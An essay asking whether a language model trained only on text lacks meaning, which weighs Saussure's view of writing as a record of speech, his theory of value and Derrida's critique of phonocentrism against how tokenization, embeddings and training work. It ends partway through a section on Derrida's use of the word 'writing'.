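# Does a language model trained only on text lack the meaning found in speech? Saussure, Derrida and symbol grounding

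## What does a text-only language model learn from, and what might it lack?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do from written text. Some are trained only on text, with no recordings, pictures, or input from a camera or robot arm. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether a text-only model can learn what words mean, or only how people arrange them.

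One source of doubt about text-only models is the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's claim that writing exists only to represent speech. It appears in his *Course in General Linguistics*, published in 1916, three years after his death. If he was right, a model that learns from writing learns from a copy of speech. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida wrote *Of Grammatology* (1967) to attack Saussure's view, but people often cite him in support of it because the book discusses speech and writing at length.

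### The argument from speech

Set out in steps, the worry runs like this:

1. Meaning belongs first to speech.
2. Writing only represents speech.
3. A text-only model has only writing.
4. So a text-only model lacks meaning.

Saussure supplies the first two steps, and Derrida attacks them. The third is an engineering claim that is roughly true of some current models.

The conclusion does not follow even if we grant all three premises. A score only represents a piece of music, yet a musician can learn the melody, the harmony and most of the rhythm from the score alone. To reach step 4, the argument also needs the premise that what writing leaves out of speech is the part that carries the meaning. The four steps do not identify that part, and there are three quite different candidates.

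A text-only language model might lack three things. The first is sound, since spelling keeps the words of an utterance but loses most of its pitch, stress, pace and hesitation. The second is a speaker who means something. Someone who says "it's raining" usually wants a listener to believe it or to take an umbrella. The people who wrote the training text had such purposes, but they can't be asked about them, and when the model produces the same sentence, there may be nobody with a purpose at all. The third is contact with the world. A model can process any number of sentences about rain without any contact with rain itself. This is the worry behind the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them.

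Sound, contact with the world and the intention to say something don't always occur together. Many people deaf from birth read and write English fluently. They lack the sound, but they mean what they write and have contact with the world. A model trained on a century of radio recordings would have plenty of sound but no more contact with rain than a model trained on the transcripts. A parrot that squawks "coffee" when it sees the pot has the sound and some contact with the thing, but few people would think it intends to say anything. So evidence that a model lacks one of the three is not yet evidence about the other two, and a remedy for one, such as adding audio, may not supply the others.

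It helps to distinguish a word's form, its concept, its referent and the speaker's intention. Suppose a colleague leans round the door and says *coffee*. The form is the sound of two syllables or, in an email, six letters. The concept is what anyone who knows the word has in mind, a bitter drink brewed from roasted beans. The referent is the thing in the world that the word picks out, here the liquid in the pot down the hall. The colleague's intention is to have ten minutes of company, whether or not she drinks coffee.

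Saussure's theory of the sign covers only half of this. For him, a sign joins a form (the signifier), which is the mental image of a sound, to a concept (the signified). The liquid in the pot is not part of the sign, and neither is the wish for company. A text-only model clearly gets the written version of the form. How much of the concept it gets depends on how much of it shows in the way people use the word in writing, and on how the model is trained.

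### How text becomes numbers

A model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes one standard method, byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours, and repeats this until the list of units reaches a set size. Common words end up whole, while rarer ones are split, so that *highest* becomes *high* and *est*. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model of 2026, NVIDIA lists a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens. Inside such a model, *coffee* is a numbered entry in a list, say 31,552, that contains neither the word's letters nor its sound.

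A token's entry number contains no information about how words are related. Neither does a row of 129,280 digits with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere, which puts *coffee* exactly as far from *tea* as from *treaty*. Models therefore use embeddings, much shorter lists of numbers that training adjusts until tokens that people use in similar ways have similar lists.

The older method of counting makes the principle easier to see. Slide a window along a large body of text and record which words turn up near which. In the textbook's example, *cherry* occurs 442 times near *pie* and twice near *computer*. Treat the two counts as an arrow, (442, 2), and compare it with other arrows by the cosine of the angle between them:

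cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose *strawberry* scores (60, 1) and *laptop* (5, 1600). The cosine of *cherry* with *strawberry* is then above 0.999, although *strawberry* is much rarer, and its cosine with *laptop* is about 0.01. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and a neural network learns them while learning to predict words, without an explicit table of counts. Newer models also compute a new list of numbers for each occurrence of a token from the text around it, so the *bank* where someone withdraws money gets a different list from the *bank* where a swimmer sits.

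### The distributional hypothesis

Text-only language models rely on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis. The American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) and the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957) held that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears, so that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Firth famously wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." For example, *coffee* and *tea* both tend to appear near *drink*, *sip* and *brew*, so a program can detect that they are related without a definition of either.

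The distributional hypothesis has a weak and a strong version, and the argument about text-only models often shifts from one to the other. The weak version is that a word's distribution is good evidence of its meaning, and the success of embeddings leaves little doubt about that. The strong version is that a word's pattern of use among other words is its meaning, or a large part of it. Embeddings cannot establish the strong version. They record likeness between words, and someone could know that *coffee* is like *tea* in forty respects without knowing what either one is. The likeness is also loose, since *hot* and *cold* are opposites but appear in much the same places, often right before *coffee*.

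An embedding differs from the symbols of early AI programs, whose makers could have swapped one label for another with no effect. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that the position of a token's vector is not arbitrary in this way, because the statistics of actual usage determine it. But they argue that the old question about grounding still applies to vectors, because the model has learned them only from text.

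### Prediction, and what comes after it

The training itself is a guessing game on an enormous scale. The probability of a whole text breaks up into a chain of guesses about the next token:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token the author wrote. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a", the author's next word was *mug*, and the model gave *mug* a probability of 5%. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 3.0. At 10%, it would be 2.3. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly to make *mug* more likely in such a context. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token. DeepSeek trained its V4 models this way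 on more than 32 trillion tokens.

A model needs more than grammar to get a low penalty. Working out who committed the murder helps it predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, and adding up a column of figures helps it predict the total. People dispute whether a model that does this understands murderers and sums or only texts about them. But the training signal comes only from comparing text with text, and at this stage the model's output has no effect outside training.

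That changes in later training. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The score may come from people who judge the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from an automatic check on whether a task succeeded. DeepSeek used both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for different domains, then merged their skills into a single model.

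The Chinese developer Z.ai describes training on tasks in unusually concrete terms in *GLM-5.3*, its documentation page for the model of that name. In one task, the model may have an engineer's working environment, with computing clusters, storage, internal documents and past experiments. It has to find out why a training system is slow, try remedies, and deliver a measurable speed-up without breaking anything. For such tasks, a separate checking program turns the outcome into a yes-or-no reward. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so the gains come from later training alone. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

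This bears on step 3. All of GLM-5.3's inputs are still text, but its parameters were set partly by whether a system really ran faster, which is a fact about machines that no author wrote down beforehand. Such facts cover only a small part of the world, which doesn't include rain or coffee. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training of this general kind matters a good deal for whether a model's words can be about things, though their case rests mainly on human feedback. At the least, "has only writing" describes the model's inputs better than it describes what shaped the model.

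### Which models still have only text

As of December 2026, most leading models take in more than text. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs for every current Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2, and text as the output. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the same inputs and marks audio and video as unsupported. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, also takes text and images, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in TrustList's software directory. Other models also take in speech. *MyMentorLLM* (2026), a study of simulated psychotherapy, used two of Google's Gemma 4 models that process speech directly, without a transcript, and reply in text.

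GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of a large model that takes only text, as Z.ai itself states. The company's *Model Overview* describes a sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the first natively multimodal model in its series, which suggests that GLM-5.3 wasn't trained on images either. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as text-only too. Newer models are replacing both. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that GLM-5.4 added vision in November (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send its requests to V4.1-Flash, which has built-in vision, until a new Pro version arrives.

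Claude and GPT-6 Astra have thus gained access to pictures but not speech. If meaning belonged first to speech, a model that can see but not hear should be no closer to meaning than one trained only on text. Few people who worry about language models would accept this. Their worry was probably always about how models connect to the world, even when they described it in terms of speech and writing.

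### Why the text-only case is still the clean test

When a model that has seen millions of photographs correctly answers that a ripe lemon is closer in colour to a canary than to a lime, nobody can tell from the answer whether it drew on the photographs or on sentences about lemons. A text-only model could only have drawn on text. Withholding speech or images from a model trained on them does not make it equivalent to a text-only model. The *MyMentorLLM* study ran each Gemma 4 model once with speech and once with text only, which is a sensible way to measure what spoken interaction adds to a conversation. But the models had already learned to process speech, so the comparison cannot be used to isolate what a model learns from text alone.

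Training on images may also do less to connect words to the world than it seems to. The model receives a picture as more tokens, up to 384 of them in an experimental vision model that DeepSeek released in August. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how vision-language models can learn from pairs of images and captions by placing matching ones near each other in a shared vector space. This is still the distributional method, with pictures added to the contexts in which a word appears. They conclude that training on several kinds of data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to refer to things. If they are right, anyone who doubts that text can connect words to the world needs to explain how pixels would.

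The test is less clean than the label "text-only" suggests. The training text includes transcripts of speech, descriptions of photographs and measurements from instruments, all produced by people with ears, purposes and a world around them. It also includes program code and tables of figures, which never represented anyone's speech and fit badly with step 2. Later training adds facts that no text supplied. The closest case to a text-only model is therefore a base model, trained only to predict the next token, but most published results about "language models" concern systems that have had substantial further training.

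## Did Saussure think meaning depends on speech?

Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (Wade Baskin's English translation, 1959) makes two claims that are in tension. The first is that writing exists only to represent speech, and the second is that sound is not what makes something a language. The argument from speech relies on the first claim and leaves out the second, which belongs to the more important part of Saussure's theory.

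### How the *Course* came to be written

Saussure gave three courses of lectures on general linguistics at the University of Geneva between 1906 and 1911, but never published them. After he died in 1913, his colleagues Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye found almost no lecture notes among his papers, because he had destroyed his drafts as soon as he had used them. Neither man had attended the courses, so they compiled the *Course in General Linguistics* from students' notebooks, using the third course as the base and fitting in material from the other two. They admit in the preface that Saussure would probably not have authorised the result. The wording of an English quotation from the book may therefore owe as much to the students, editors and translator as to Saussure, so a single phrase is weak evidence of what he thought.

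Scholars have since published many of Saussure's own notes, including a large set found in the 1990s in the orangery of his family's house in Geneva. Rudolf Engler's critical edition divides the *Course* into 3,281 segments and prints each beside the matching notes. Some specialists now accuse the book's editors, Bally and Sechehaye, of falsifying Saussure's thought. Boris Gasparov, who recounts this history in *Lost and not found* (2017), finds these attacks too harsh and wants people to read the *Course* and the notes together.

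According to Gasparov, Saussure's notes give more weight than the *Course* does to *parole*, his term for what individuals do with a language on particular occasions, and to the way each use can disturb the whole system. But *parole* contrasts with *langue*, the system that speakers share, rather than with writing, so this doesn't help the argument from speech. The manuscripts agree with the *Course* on the role of sound. For a chapter in De George's collection *Semiotic Themes* (1981), the linguist W. Keith Percival worked from Saussure's manuscripts and his students' notes rather than the *Course*. He reports that Saussure considered the physical character of signs secondary, since a system of signs works the same however people make the signs physically distinct.

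### What a sign joins together

Saussure rejects the obvious picture of a language as a list of names for things, in which *arbor* is just what the Romans called a tree. This picture assumes that people had their ideas sorted before they had words for them, and it makes the link between a name and a thing look much simpler than it is. Both halves of his sign are in the mind, even the signifier, which he calls a sound-image. We can recite a poem in our heads without moving our lips, and all the words are there even though we have made no sound.

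Saussure counts little of speech as language. In his sketch of a conversation, a concept in the first speaker's brain calls up a sound-image, the brain sends impulses to the vocal organs, and sound waves travel to the listener, whose brain goes through the steps in reverse. Saussure places language only where sound-image and concept meet, which leaves out the muscles and the sound waves. He compares the vocal organs to the electrical equipment that sends Morse code but is not part of the code, and a language to a symphony, which stays the same when the musicians play wrong notes.

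Saussure calls the bond between signifier and signified arbitrary because the two have no natural connection. The idea of a sister has no natural link to the sounds of the French *sœur*, and an ox is a *bœuf* in French but an *Ochs* in German. An individual speaker still cannot change an established word. Saussure contrasts such signs with symbols like the scales of justice, which suit their meaning in a way that a chariot would not. He considers words that imitate sounds as a possible exception, but thinks them few and marginal. The French *glas*, a knell, may sound like a tolling bell, but only through accidental sound changes from the Latin *classicum*, a trumpet call. If he is right, the sound of a word serves mainly to distinguish it from other words.

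Saussure deliberately leaves referents out of the sign. In a manuscript note that Percival translates, he calls it an accident when a sign corresponds to something the senses can perceive, such as a horse or the sun. He adds that if signs rested on objects, linguistics would cease to be what it is.

Percival thinks this attack is partly mistaken, because none of the theories he surveys, from Aristotle's to John Stuart Mill's, treats meanings as objects and nothing more. The Stoics had already distinguished the sound *Dion*, what the sound signifies, and Dion himself. Including the man as well as the meaning let them explain falsehood. Someone who says "it is night" during the day says something meaningful that doesn't match the facts. Saussure's sign consists only of a signifier and a signified, so it leaves out the facts needed to explain the mismatch. Saussure never denies that *tree* refers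 to trees, but he doesn't explain how it does, and we can't tell from his theory alone whether a text-only model's words refer to things in the world.

### The case against writing

Saussure's chapter on writing mostly attacks other linguists. They worked largely from old texts, and Saussure thought this had led them to mistake letters for sounds. Jacob Grimm, for instance, thought the *th* in transcriptions of Germanic words stood for a double sound, when it was a single sound written with two letters. Saussure says that language and writing are separate systems of signs, and that the second "exists for the sole purpose of representing the first". He holds that only the spoken word is the object of linguistics, and he compares giving more importance to the written word to thinking that we learn more about people from their photographs than from looking at them.

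Saussure thinks people overrate writing because written words look permanent, visual impressions last longer than sounds, and schools teach from books, so people forget that they learned to speak first. He argues that languages survive very well without writing. The oldest Lithuanian texts date only from 1540, yet their language gives a more faithful picture of the ancestor of the Indo-European languages than the Latin of 300 BC does. In Old High German, a weak *y* sound left no trace in spelling for about three centuries, but speakers must have preserved some trace of it, because around 1180 it reappeared as a change in the preceding vowel.

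Spelling also misleads, which is why Saussure calls writing "not a guise for language but a disguise". The main reason is that pronunciation keeps changing after spelling has stopped. The French once wrote their word for king as they pronounced it, *rei* in the eleventh century and *roi* in the thirteenth. The spelling then stayed the same while the pronunciation changed to *rwa*. The extreme case is *oiseau* ("bird"), pronounced *wazo*, in which none of the sounds has its own letter.

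Saussure considers it even worse that spelling can change how people speak. The French surname Lefèvre comes from the Latin *faber* and had a learned spelling, *Lefebvre*, with a *b* that recalled the Latin. Older writing did not distinguish *v* from *u*, so readers took the name for *Lefebure*. Eventually people said it that way, pronouncing a *b* that had never been part of the spoken French name and a *u* that came from a misreading. Saussure classes such cases as monstrosities, a judgement that Derrida later used against him.

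These complaints are about pronunciation and its history. A foreigner who has learned French from books may know that *oiseau* means "bird" without knowing how to pronounce it. Someone reading a medieval letter for its content has much less reason to distrust the spelling than someone trying to reconstruct the sounds of medieval French. Saussure never argues in the chapter that a text loses the meaning of the words it records.

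A few pages later, though, Saussure concedes that while we spell out an unfamiliar word letter by letter, we take in a common one at a glance, "independently of its letters", and its image then has an ideographic value. He defines an ideographic sign as one that stands for a whole word, and so for the idea behind it, without showing the word's sounds. His example is Chinese. For a Chinese reader, he says, the character and the spoken word are both symbols of the idea. He adds that when two words sound alike in conversation, a speaker may write them down to be clear.

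If fluent French readers treat *oiseau* in this way, its poor fit with *wazo* hardly matters to them. Saussure defends some odd spellings because they distinguish words that sound the same, such as *tant* ("so much") and *temps* ("weather"). He doesn't say that readers skip the sound-image altogether, so he isn't admitting that writing can express ideas without help from speech. But these spellings do more than represent speech, because they mark differences that can't be heard.

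### Value, or what makes a word the word it is

Saussure's theory of value starts from the question of what makes two utterances the same word. A lecturer who says "Gentlemen!" several times pronounces it a little differently each time, and may not mean quite the same by it, yet everyone hears the same word. Saussure compares words to the 8:25 p.m. train from Geneva to Paris. Tomorrow the engine, carriages and crew may all be different, but it will be the same train because its route and departure time distinguish it from other trains. He contrasts this with a stolen suit, whose owner wants that very cloth back.

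Saussure gives a neater example from chess. If a knight goes missing during a game, the players can replace it with any object, even one that looks nothing like a knight, as long as they give it the same value. The carved wood means nothing to a player apart from its place in the game. Replacing wooden pieces with ivory ones doesn't affect the game, but adding a piece would change its "grammar".

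He applies this first to concepts. French *mouton* can mean what English *sheep* means, but the two words differ in value because *mouton* also covers the meat, for which English has a second word, *mutton*. Near-synonyms limit each other in the same way. If French lost *redouter*, one of its words for fearing, *craindre* and *avoir peur* would take over its content. French also uses *louer* for both sides of renting a house, while German has *mieten* for the tenant and *vermieten* for the landlord. Saussure argues that if words were labels for ready-made concepts, each would have an exact equivalent in every other language. Since they don't, he concludes that concepts must get their boundaries from the system of words.

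This is a good argument about boundaries, but it doesn't show that a concept is nothing except its boundaries. For that stronger conclusion, Saussure relies on the claim that thought without language is a shapeless mass in which nothing is distinct. He says that philosophers and linguists have always agreed on this. Few psychologists would agree today, since infants and animals can tell many kinds of things apart without words.

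Saussure's comparison with money is more moderate. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, one has to know how it compares with a one-franc piece and that it buys a certain amount of bread. Similarly, a word has relations to other words and also stands for an idea. His most famous formula, that in language there are only differences "without positive terms", therefore needs the qualification he immediately adds. The formula holds for signifiers alone and for signifieds alone, but the pairing of the two is a positive fact. Value is the part of his theory that can be compared with embeddings, and the qualification matters for that comparison too.

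Saussure then makes the same argument about sounds. French speakers can pronounce *r* at the back of the mouth, trill it with the tip of the tongue, or even make it like the *ch* in German *Bach*, and they will still be saying the same words. German speakers can't replace *r* with *ch*, because German has to keep the two sounds apart. A sound only has to differ from the other sounds in its language. Sound itself is secondary, a material that language uses much as coins use silver. A five-franc coin may contain silver worth less than half that amount and still buy five francs' worth of bread. This is what Saussure means by calling language a form and not a substance.

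To make the point clearer he turns, of all things, to writing, where he finds "an identical state of affairs":

1. The signs are arbitrary. Nothing connects the letter *t* with the sound that it stands for.
2. Their value lies in their differences. One person may write *t* in several ways, as long as nobody can confuse it with that person's *l* or *d*.
3. They work only by contrast with each other, within a fixed set of letters.
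4. The means of producing them is unimportant. A letter is the same letter in white or black, from a pen or a chisel.

Saussure thus uses writing, which he had called a disguise, to illustrate how language works. The fourth point applies to spoken words as well. If only the contrasts between signs matter, a community could in principle replace its sounds with gestures or marks and keep its language, provided the new signs preserved all the contrasts.

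Saussure comes close to saying outright that meaning does not depend on speech. The American linguist William Dwight Whitney had claimed that people use the voice by luck and might just as well have chosen gestures. Saussure thinks that nature more or less imposed the voice on us, but he agrees with Whitney on what he calls the essential point: language is a convention, and it doesn't matter what kind of sign people agree on. He says the ability natural to human beings is constructing a system of distinct signs for distinct ideas, rather than oral speech. As evidence, he cites patients with brain damage whose problems with speech are closely linked to their problems with writing, which suggests that both rely on a general faculty for signs. The sign languages of deaf communities, which linguists now recognise as full languages, are better evidence than any he had.

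### Are the two claims consistent?

Saussure gives speech priority over writing, both as the proper object of linguistics and as what comes first in history and in each child's life. But his theory of value doesn't require signifiers to be sounds. Although the two positions are compatible, the theory doesn't support giving speech priority, and that priority is no reason to think that meaning needs sound.

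Paul Thibault makes the best case for Saussure's consistency in his lecture *Speech and Writing*. He argues that Saussure put speech first only as a matter of method, for reasons that were good at the time. Most languages have never had a written form, and nineteenth-century linguists had relied so heavily on texts that speech needed more attention. Written traditions also include rules about how people ought to write, and spelling changes at a different pace from speech, so a linguist who mixes the two will misdescribe both. None of these reasons makes sound part of the nature of language. On Thibault's reading, a linguist could describe written French as a second system, which combines concepts with visible differences instead of audible ones, and keep all of Saussure's basic principles.

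This reading fits the theory of value well, but it fits the chapter on writing less well, because Saussure doesn't sound there like someone choosing a method. He calls the bond of sound the "only true bond" that holds a language together over time. He also says that the *sole* purpose of writing is to represent speech, which a researcher who merely prefers to study speech has no need to claim. He argues too that the signifier, because it is auditory, unfolds in a single line through time, and that the whole mechanism of language depends on this. He does derive an important principle from sound here, but as he points out, a line of print has an order too, so the principle would not exclude writing. He probably overstated the case against writing, beyond what his theory of signs needs, because he was arguing with colleagues who trusted writing too much.

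### What remains of the argument from speech

Saussure clearly held the second step of the argument, that writing only represents speech. He held the first step, that meaning belongs first to speech, only in the sense that speech comes first in time or in the order of study. The argument works only if "first" means that the sound carries the meaning, which contradicts his account of value. In that account, sound contributes only differences, and letters can supply them too.

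Speech and writing don't supply quite the same contrasts. English spells the noun *record* and the verb *record* the same way, although speakers distinguish them by stress, and it spells *two* and *too* differently, although they sound alike. On Saussure's principles, a text-only model therefore learns a slightly different system of contrasts than a listener does. The difference is real, but far smaller than the difference between having meaning and lacking it.

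Saussure says we can easily learn how dead languages work even though nobody speaks them any more, and that we can learn Old Slavic without even knowing who its original speakers were. Before he attacks writing, he also says that dictionaries and grammars can represent a language accurately, because a limited number of written symbols can stand for its limited number of sounds. So he thought that someone with only texts could learn the system of a language. But he had in mind people who already had a first language and experience of the world, and a model has neither when its training starts.

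Saussure doesn't support either side on whether meaning requires a speaker's intention or contact with the world. He assigned intentions to *parole* and left referents out of the sign because he wanted to describe the system that speakers share. That choice is not evidence that a speaker, or a model, could do without intentions or referents.

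## Did Derrida put speech first, and do signs refer only to other signs?

Derrida did not put speech first. In *Of Grammatology* (1967), he argues that Saussure's own theory of the sign gives no reason to rank speech above writing. Most of his explicit discussion of Saussure is in one chapter, "Linguistics and Grammatology" (grammatology is the study of writing), according to *Saussure and Derrida* (2006), an essay in the Cambridge companion to Saussure. It is harder to settle whether Derrida thought that signs refer only to other signs, because he wrote several sentences that suggest they do.

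### Phonocentrism

Derrida uses the term "phonocentrism" for the view that speech is closer to meaning than writing is. He traces it to Aristotle, who held that spoken words symbolise experiences in the mind and written words symbolise spoken ones. On this view, the voice expresses a thought directly, and writing is only the sign of a sign. Speaking can feel like that because we hear our words as we think them and the sound is gone at once, so the meaning seems immediately present. A letter, by contrast, remains after its writer has left.

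Derrida thinks phonocentrism rests on a deeper belief, which he calls logocentrism. This is the belief that a meaning lies behind our signs, fully present to some mind, human or divine, and that this meaning needs no sign. He treats Saussure as a telling example of this tradition and says that Saussure's personal intentions are not his main target.

### Saussure against Saussure

If nothing in nature ties the idea of a sister to the sounds of *sœur*, then nothing in nature ties it to sounds rather than letters. Saussure could say that each pairing of sound and idea is arbitrary while the voice in general still has a natural bond with meaning. Derrida replies that if all signs are institutions, no class of signifiers can be naturally superior to another. This reply is a little too quick. Convention decides which coin is worth a pound, but some materials still make better coins than others.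 Likewise, the voice may suit human beings better than the pen, since it works in the dark and leaves the hands free. But these advantages don't bring a sound any closer to what it means, and phonocentrism depends on that closeness.

Saussure also called writing an image of speech. Derrida objects that a sign is not an image by Saussure's own definitions, and the letter *t* does not resemble the sound it stands for. He compares the case against writing to the logic Freud found in dreams, where incompatible arguments support the same wish. In Freud's example, a man accused of damaging a borrowed kettle insists that he returned it undamaged, that it already had a hole, and that he never borrowed it. Derrida is right about the word "image", but a code can represent something without resembling it, as Morse code represents letters. Writing could therefore be a conventional code for speech even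 though its signs are arbitrary.

Saussure's theory of value gives Derrida a stronger argument. Derrida points out that the senses can never perceive a difference by itself. English speakers hear the *p* in *pat* and the *b* in *bat*, but the difference between them isn't a third sound. If signs get their value from differences, then language is not by nature made of sound. Saussure drew that conclusion himself, so he had to exclude sound from language, even though he had excluded writing because he thought sound had a natural bond with meaning.

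The two reasons for ranking writing below speech, that it is a sign of a sign and that it works by convention, therefore apply to speech as well. A spoken word also depends on other signs for its value, and its meaning is also conventional. Derrida concludes that if writing is a sign of a sign, so is every sign. He also rejects the idea that spelling's influence on speech, as when people began to pronounce the *b* in *Lefebvre*, is an unlucky accident. In his view, writing could "usurp" the place of speech only because the two have a common root.

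Derrida calls this root arche-writing, the structure of differences and repeatable marks that both speech and writing need. He says the only part of the concept of writing that we can't do without is the "durable institution of a sign". Spoken words have this too, because the next speaker can still use a word after its sound dies away.

### What arche-writing does not claim

Derrida isn't making a claim about prehistory, even though the prefix *arche-* comes from the Greek for "origin" or "beginning". He says that he doesn't want to rehabilitate writing in the ordinary sense, or to reverse the order of dependence where that order is evident. The linguists Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle had objected that people learn to read and write only after they have mastered speech. Derrida doubts that anyone could prove this rigorously, but his better reply is that what comes later need not be parasitic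 on what came before. Most children walk before they swim, for example, but swimming doesn't represent walking.

The comparison between writing and swimming somewhat understates how much writing depends on speech, since children often learn to read by sounding words out, while learning to swim involves very little walking. Derrida can accept this. He calls the derived status of writing "real and massive", and objects only to the inference that there must once have been a pure speech without any of the features people blame on writing.

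Derrida doesn't rank written marks above sound either. If sound loses its privilege, he says, written marks don't gain it, because other materials can replace them just as easily. So he doesn't support the opposite mistake, that a text-only model learns language in its truest form.

Derrida says that arche-writing can never be the object of a science. No inscription or recording could count directly for or against it, so we have to judge the idea by the argument for it.

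### Différance and the trace

The French verb *différer* means both "to differ" and "to defer", and Derrida's noun *différance* covers both meanings. Its *a* is a small joke against phonocentrism, because *différance* sounds exactly like *différence* in French. Gunkel (2026) recounts in *The Differance Engine* that when Derrida lectured on the term to the French Society of Philosophy in 1968, he had to tell his listeners which spelling he meant.

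The differing is Saussure's theory of value again. The deferring concerns time. Someone who reads "The port was" can't yet tell whether to think of ships or wine, and has to wait for "decanted at eight". Later words like these usually resolve ordinary ambiguity. Derrida makes the stronger claim that no later sign fully settles the meaning, because that sign also depends on others. Gunkel compares this to a dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more words.

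A trace is what each sign keeps of the signs that it is not. To hear a *b* as a *b*, a listener must keep some sense of the *p* that the speaker didn't say. The listener must also hold on to the start of a word while hearing its end. Here Derrida draws on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Husserl held that each present moment retains the moment just past, which is how we hear a melody rather than single notes. Phonocentrism relies on a moment in which voice and meaning are present together. If Husserl is right about time, that moment always includes something absent, even when we talk silently to ourselves.

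Unlike a footprint, which is left by a foot, Derrida's trace has no original, because there was never a first sign that was complete in itself and only later came to differ from others. He admits that an "originary trace" is a contradiction in ordinary logic, and he wants readers to work through the concept and then cross it out. We can avoid the contradiction by saying more plainly that signs and their differences arise together, so neither comes first, which seems to be enough for language.

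### Peirce and the chain of signs

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of signs has three elements, one more than Saussure's. For Peirce, a sign stands for an object and produces an interpretant, which is a further sign of the same object. A driver passes a road sign with a picture of a deer and thinks that there may be deer about. That thought is the interpretant. It can lead to another, such as a warning to the passenger, and Peirce says that the series goes on "ad infinitum".

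Derrida praises Peirce for going very far towards dismantling what Derrida calls the transcendental signified, a meaning that would end the series of signs because it needed no further sign to explain it. Examples would be an idea in the mind of God or a thought that someone grasps completely without words. Derrida calls the desire for such a meaning logocentrism. He also notes Peirce's remark that symbols grow out of other signs, particularly icons, which resemble what they stand for. Since icons are signs too, on Derrida's reading even the origins of symbols lie in other signs. He concludes that "the thing itself is a sign."

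Peirce scholars have objected to this reading. Buczynska-Garewicz (1992) points out that Peirce's many definitions of the sign always mention an object, and that Peirce also believed in truth and in a final interpretant, roughly the interpretation that enough inquiry would settle on. McNabb, in *Omne Symbolum de Symbolo*, also finds important differences between Peirce and Derrida, and explores parts of Peirce's work that Derrida ignored. The definition that Derrida himself quotes supports their objection, because it requires each interpretant to refer to the same object as the sign before it. A series of signs can therefore be endless and still be about one thing, just as the driver's thought and the warning to the passenger are both about deer.

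Derrida's answer is that nobody perceives an object without interpreting it. Even a driver who sees the deer itself is interpreting a brown shape between the trees as a deer. This is plausible as a claim about how we come to know things, but it doesn't follow that the deer is made of signs, or that the driver's warning was about something other than a deer.

The slogan "signs refer only to other signs" confuses how a word gets its meaning with what it refers to. *Deer* gets its value from its contrast with words such as *elk*, and people explain it with other words, perhaps "a hoofed animal, often with antlers". Derrida argues that neither the contrasts nor the explanations end in a meaning outside all signs. Speakers still use *deer* to refer to animals. Gunkel's wording shows how easy it is to confuse meaning with reference. He first defines différance as the way signs get meaning "not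 by referring to a stable referent" but through other signs, and later says more cautiously that signs don't get it "principally or exclusively" by reference to things outside the system.

Derrida is partly to blame for the slogan. He also writes in *Of Grammatology* that once there is meaning "there are nothing but signs", and that writing involves the absence of "the thing or the referent". The second remark is true in the sense that people can read about deer with no deer nearby, but he did little to keep readers from confusing this kind of absence with absence from the world.

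### "Il n'y a pas de hors-texte"

Derrida's most notorious sentence comes from a later chapter of *Of Grammatology*, on reading Jean-Jacques Rousseau. The usual English version is "there is nothing outside the text", which sounds as if only books exist. In French publishing, an *hors-texte* is a plate that the printer makes separately and inserts in the book, so "there is no outside-text" is a closer translation. On the same page, Derrida calls traditional commentary an "indispensable guardrail", without which critics could say almost anything.

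Derrida explained the sentence in the afterword to *Limited Inc* (1988), in reply to questions from the literary scholar Gerald Graff. He says it means only that there is nothing outside context. What he calls a text includes economic, historical and institutional structures, and "all possible referents". He calls it naive to think he had denied referents or shut them up in a book. He claims that "one cannot refer to this 'real' except in an interpretive experience".

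Graff asked Derrida whether his philosophy was consistent with his earlier remarks on apartheid, in which he had spoken of its "massively present reality" and of the need to call a thing by its name. Derrida answered in *Limited Inc* that he had never denied that there are truth, reference and stable contexts, and that his question was how they are possible. He said he firmly believed in scientific objectivity "in a given situation", but added that the value people place on objectivity has its own history. He also rejected the idea that texts can mean anything at all. Undecidability, in his sense, is a wavering between definite possibilities, as when *port* could mean either a harbour or a wine.

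The guardrail suggests that Derrida had held something like the moderate view all along, rather than retreating to it 21 years after *Of Grammatology*. But if "text" includes the whole history of the world, the claim that nothing lies outside it excludes nothing. In a letter to Philosophy Now, the philosopher Raymond Tallis argues that once we remove the errors from *Of Grammatology*, all that remains is the truism that language is neither a mirror nor a clear window. Tallis is right that the moderate view is much less exciting than the slogan. But it isn't a truism, because it conflicts with Husserl's belief in a layer of meaning beneath all expression, and with any other theory on which a thought can have its full meaning before its thinker has any signs.

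### Does "writing" change its meaning along the way?

Over the chapter, the meaning of "writing" changes from marks on a surface to the structure of every sign. If the argument depended on treating these meanings as the same, it would be a play on words, like concluding that birds swim by defining "swimming" as any movement through a medium.

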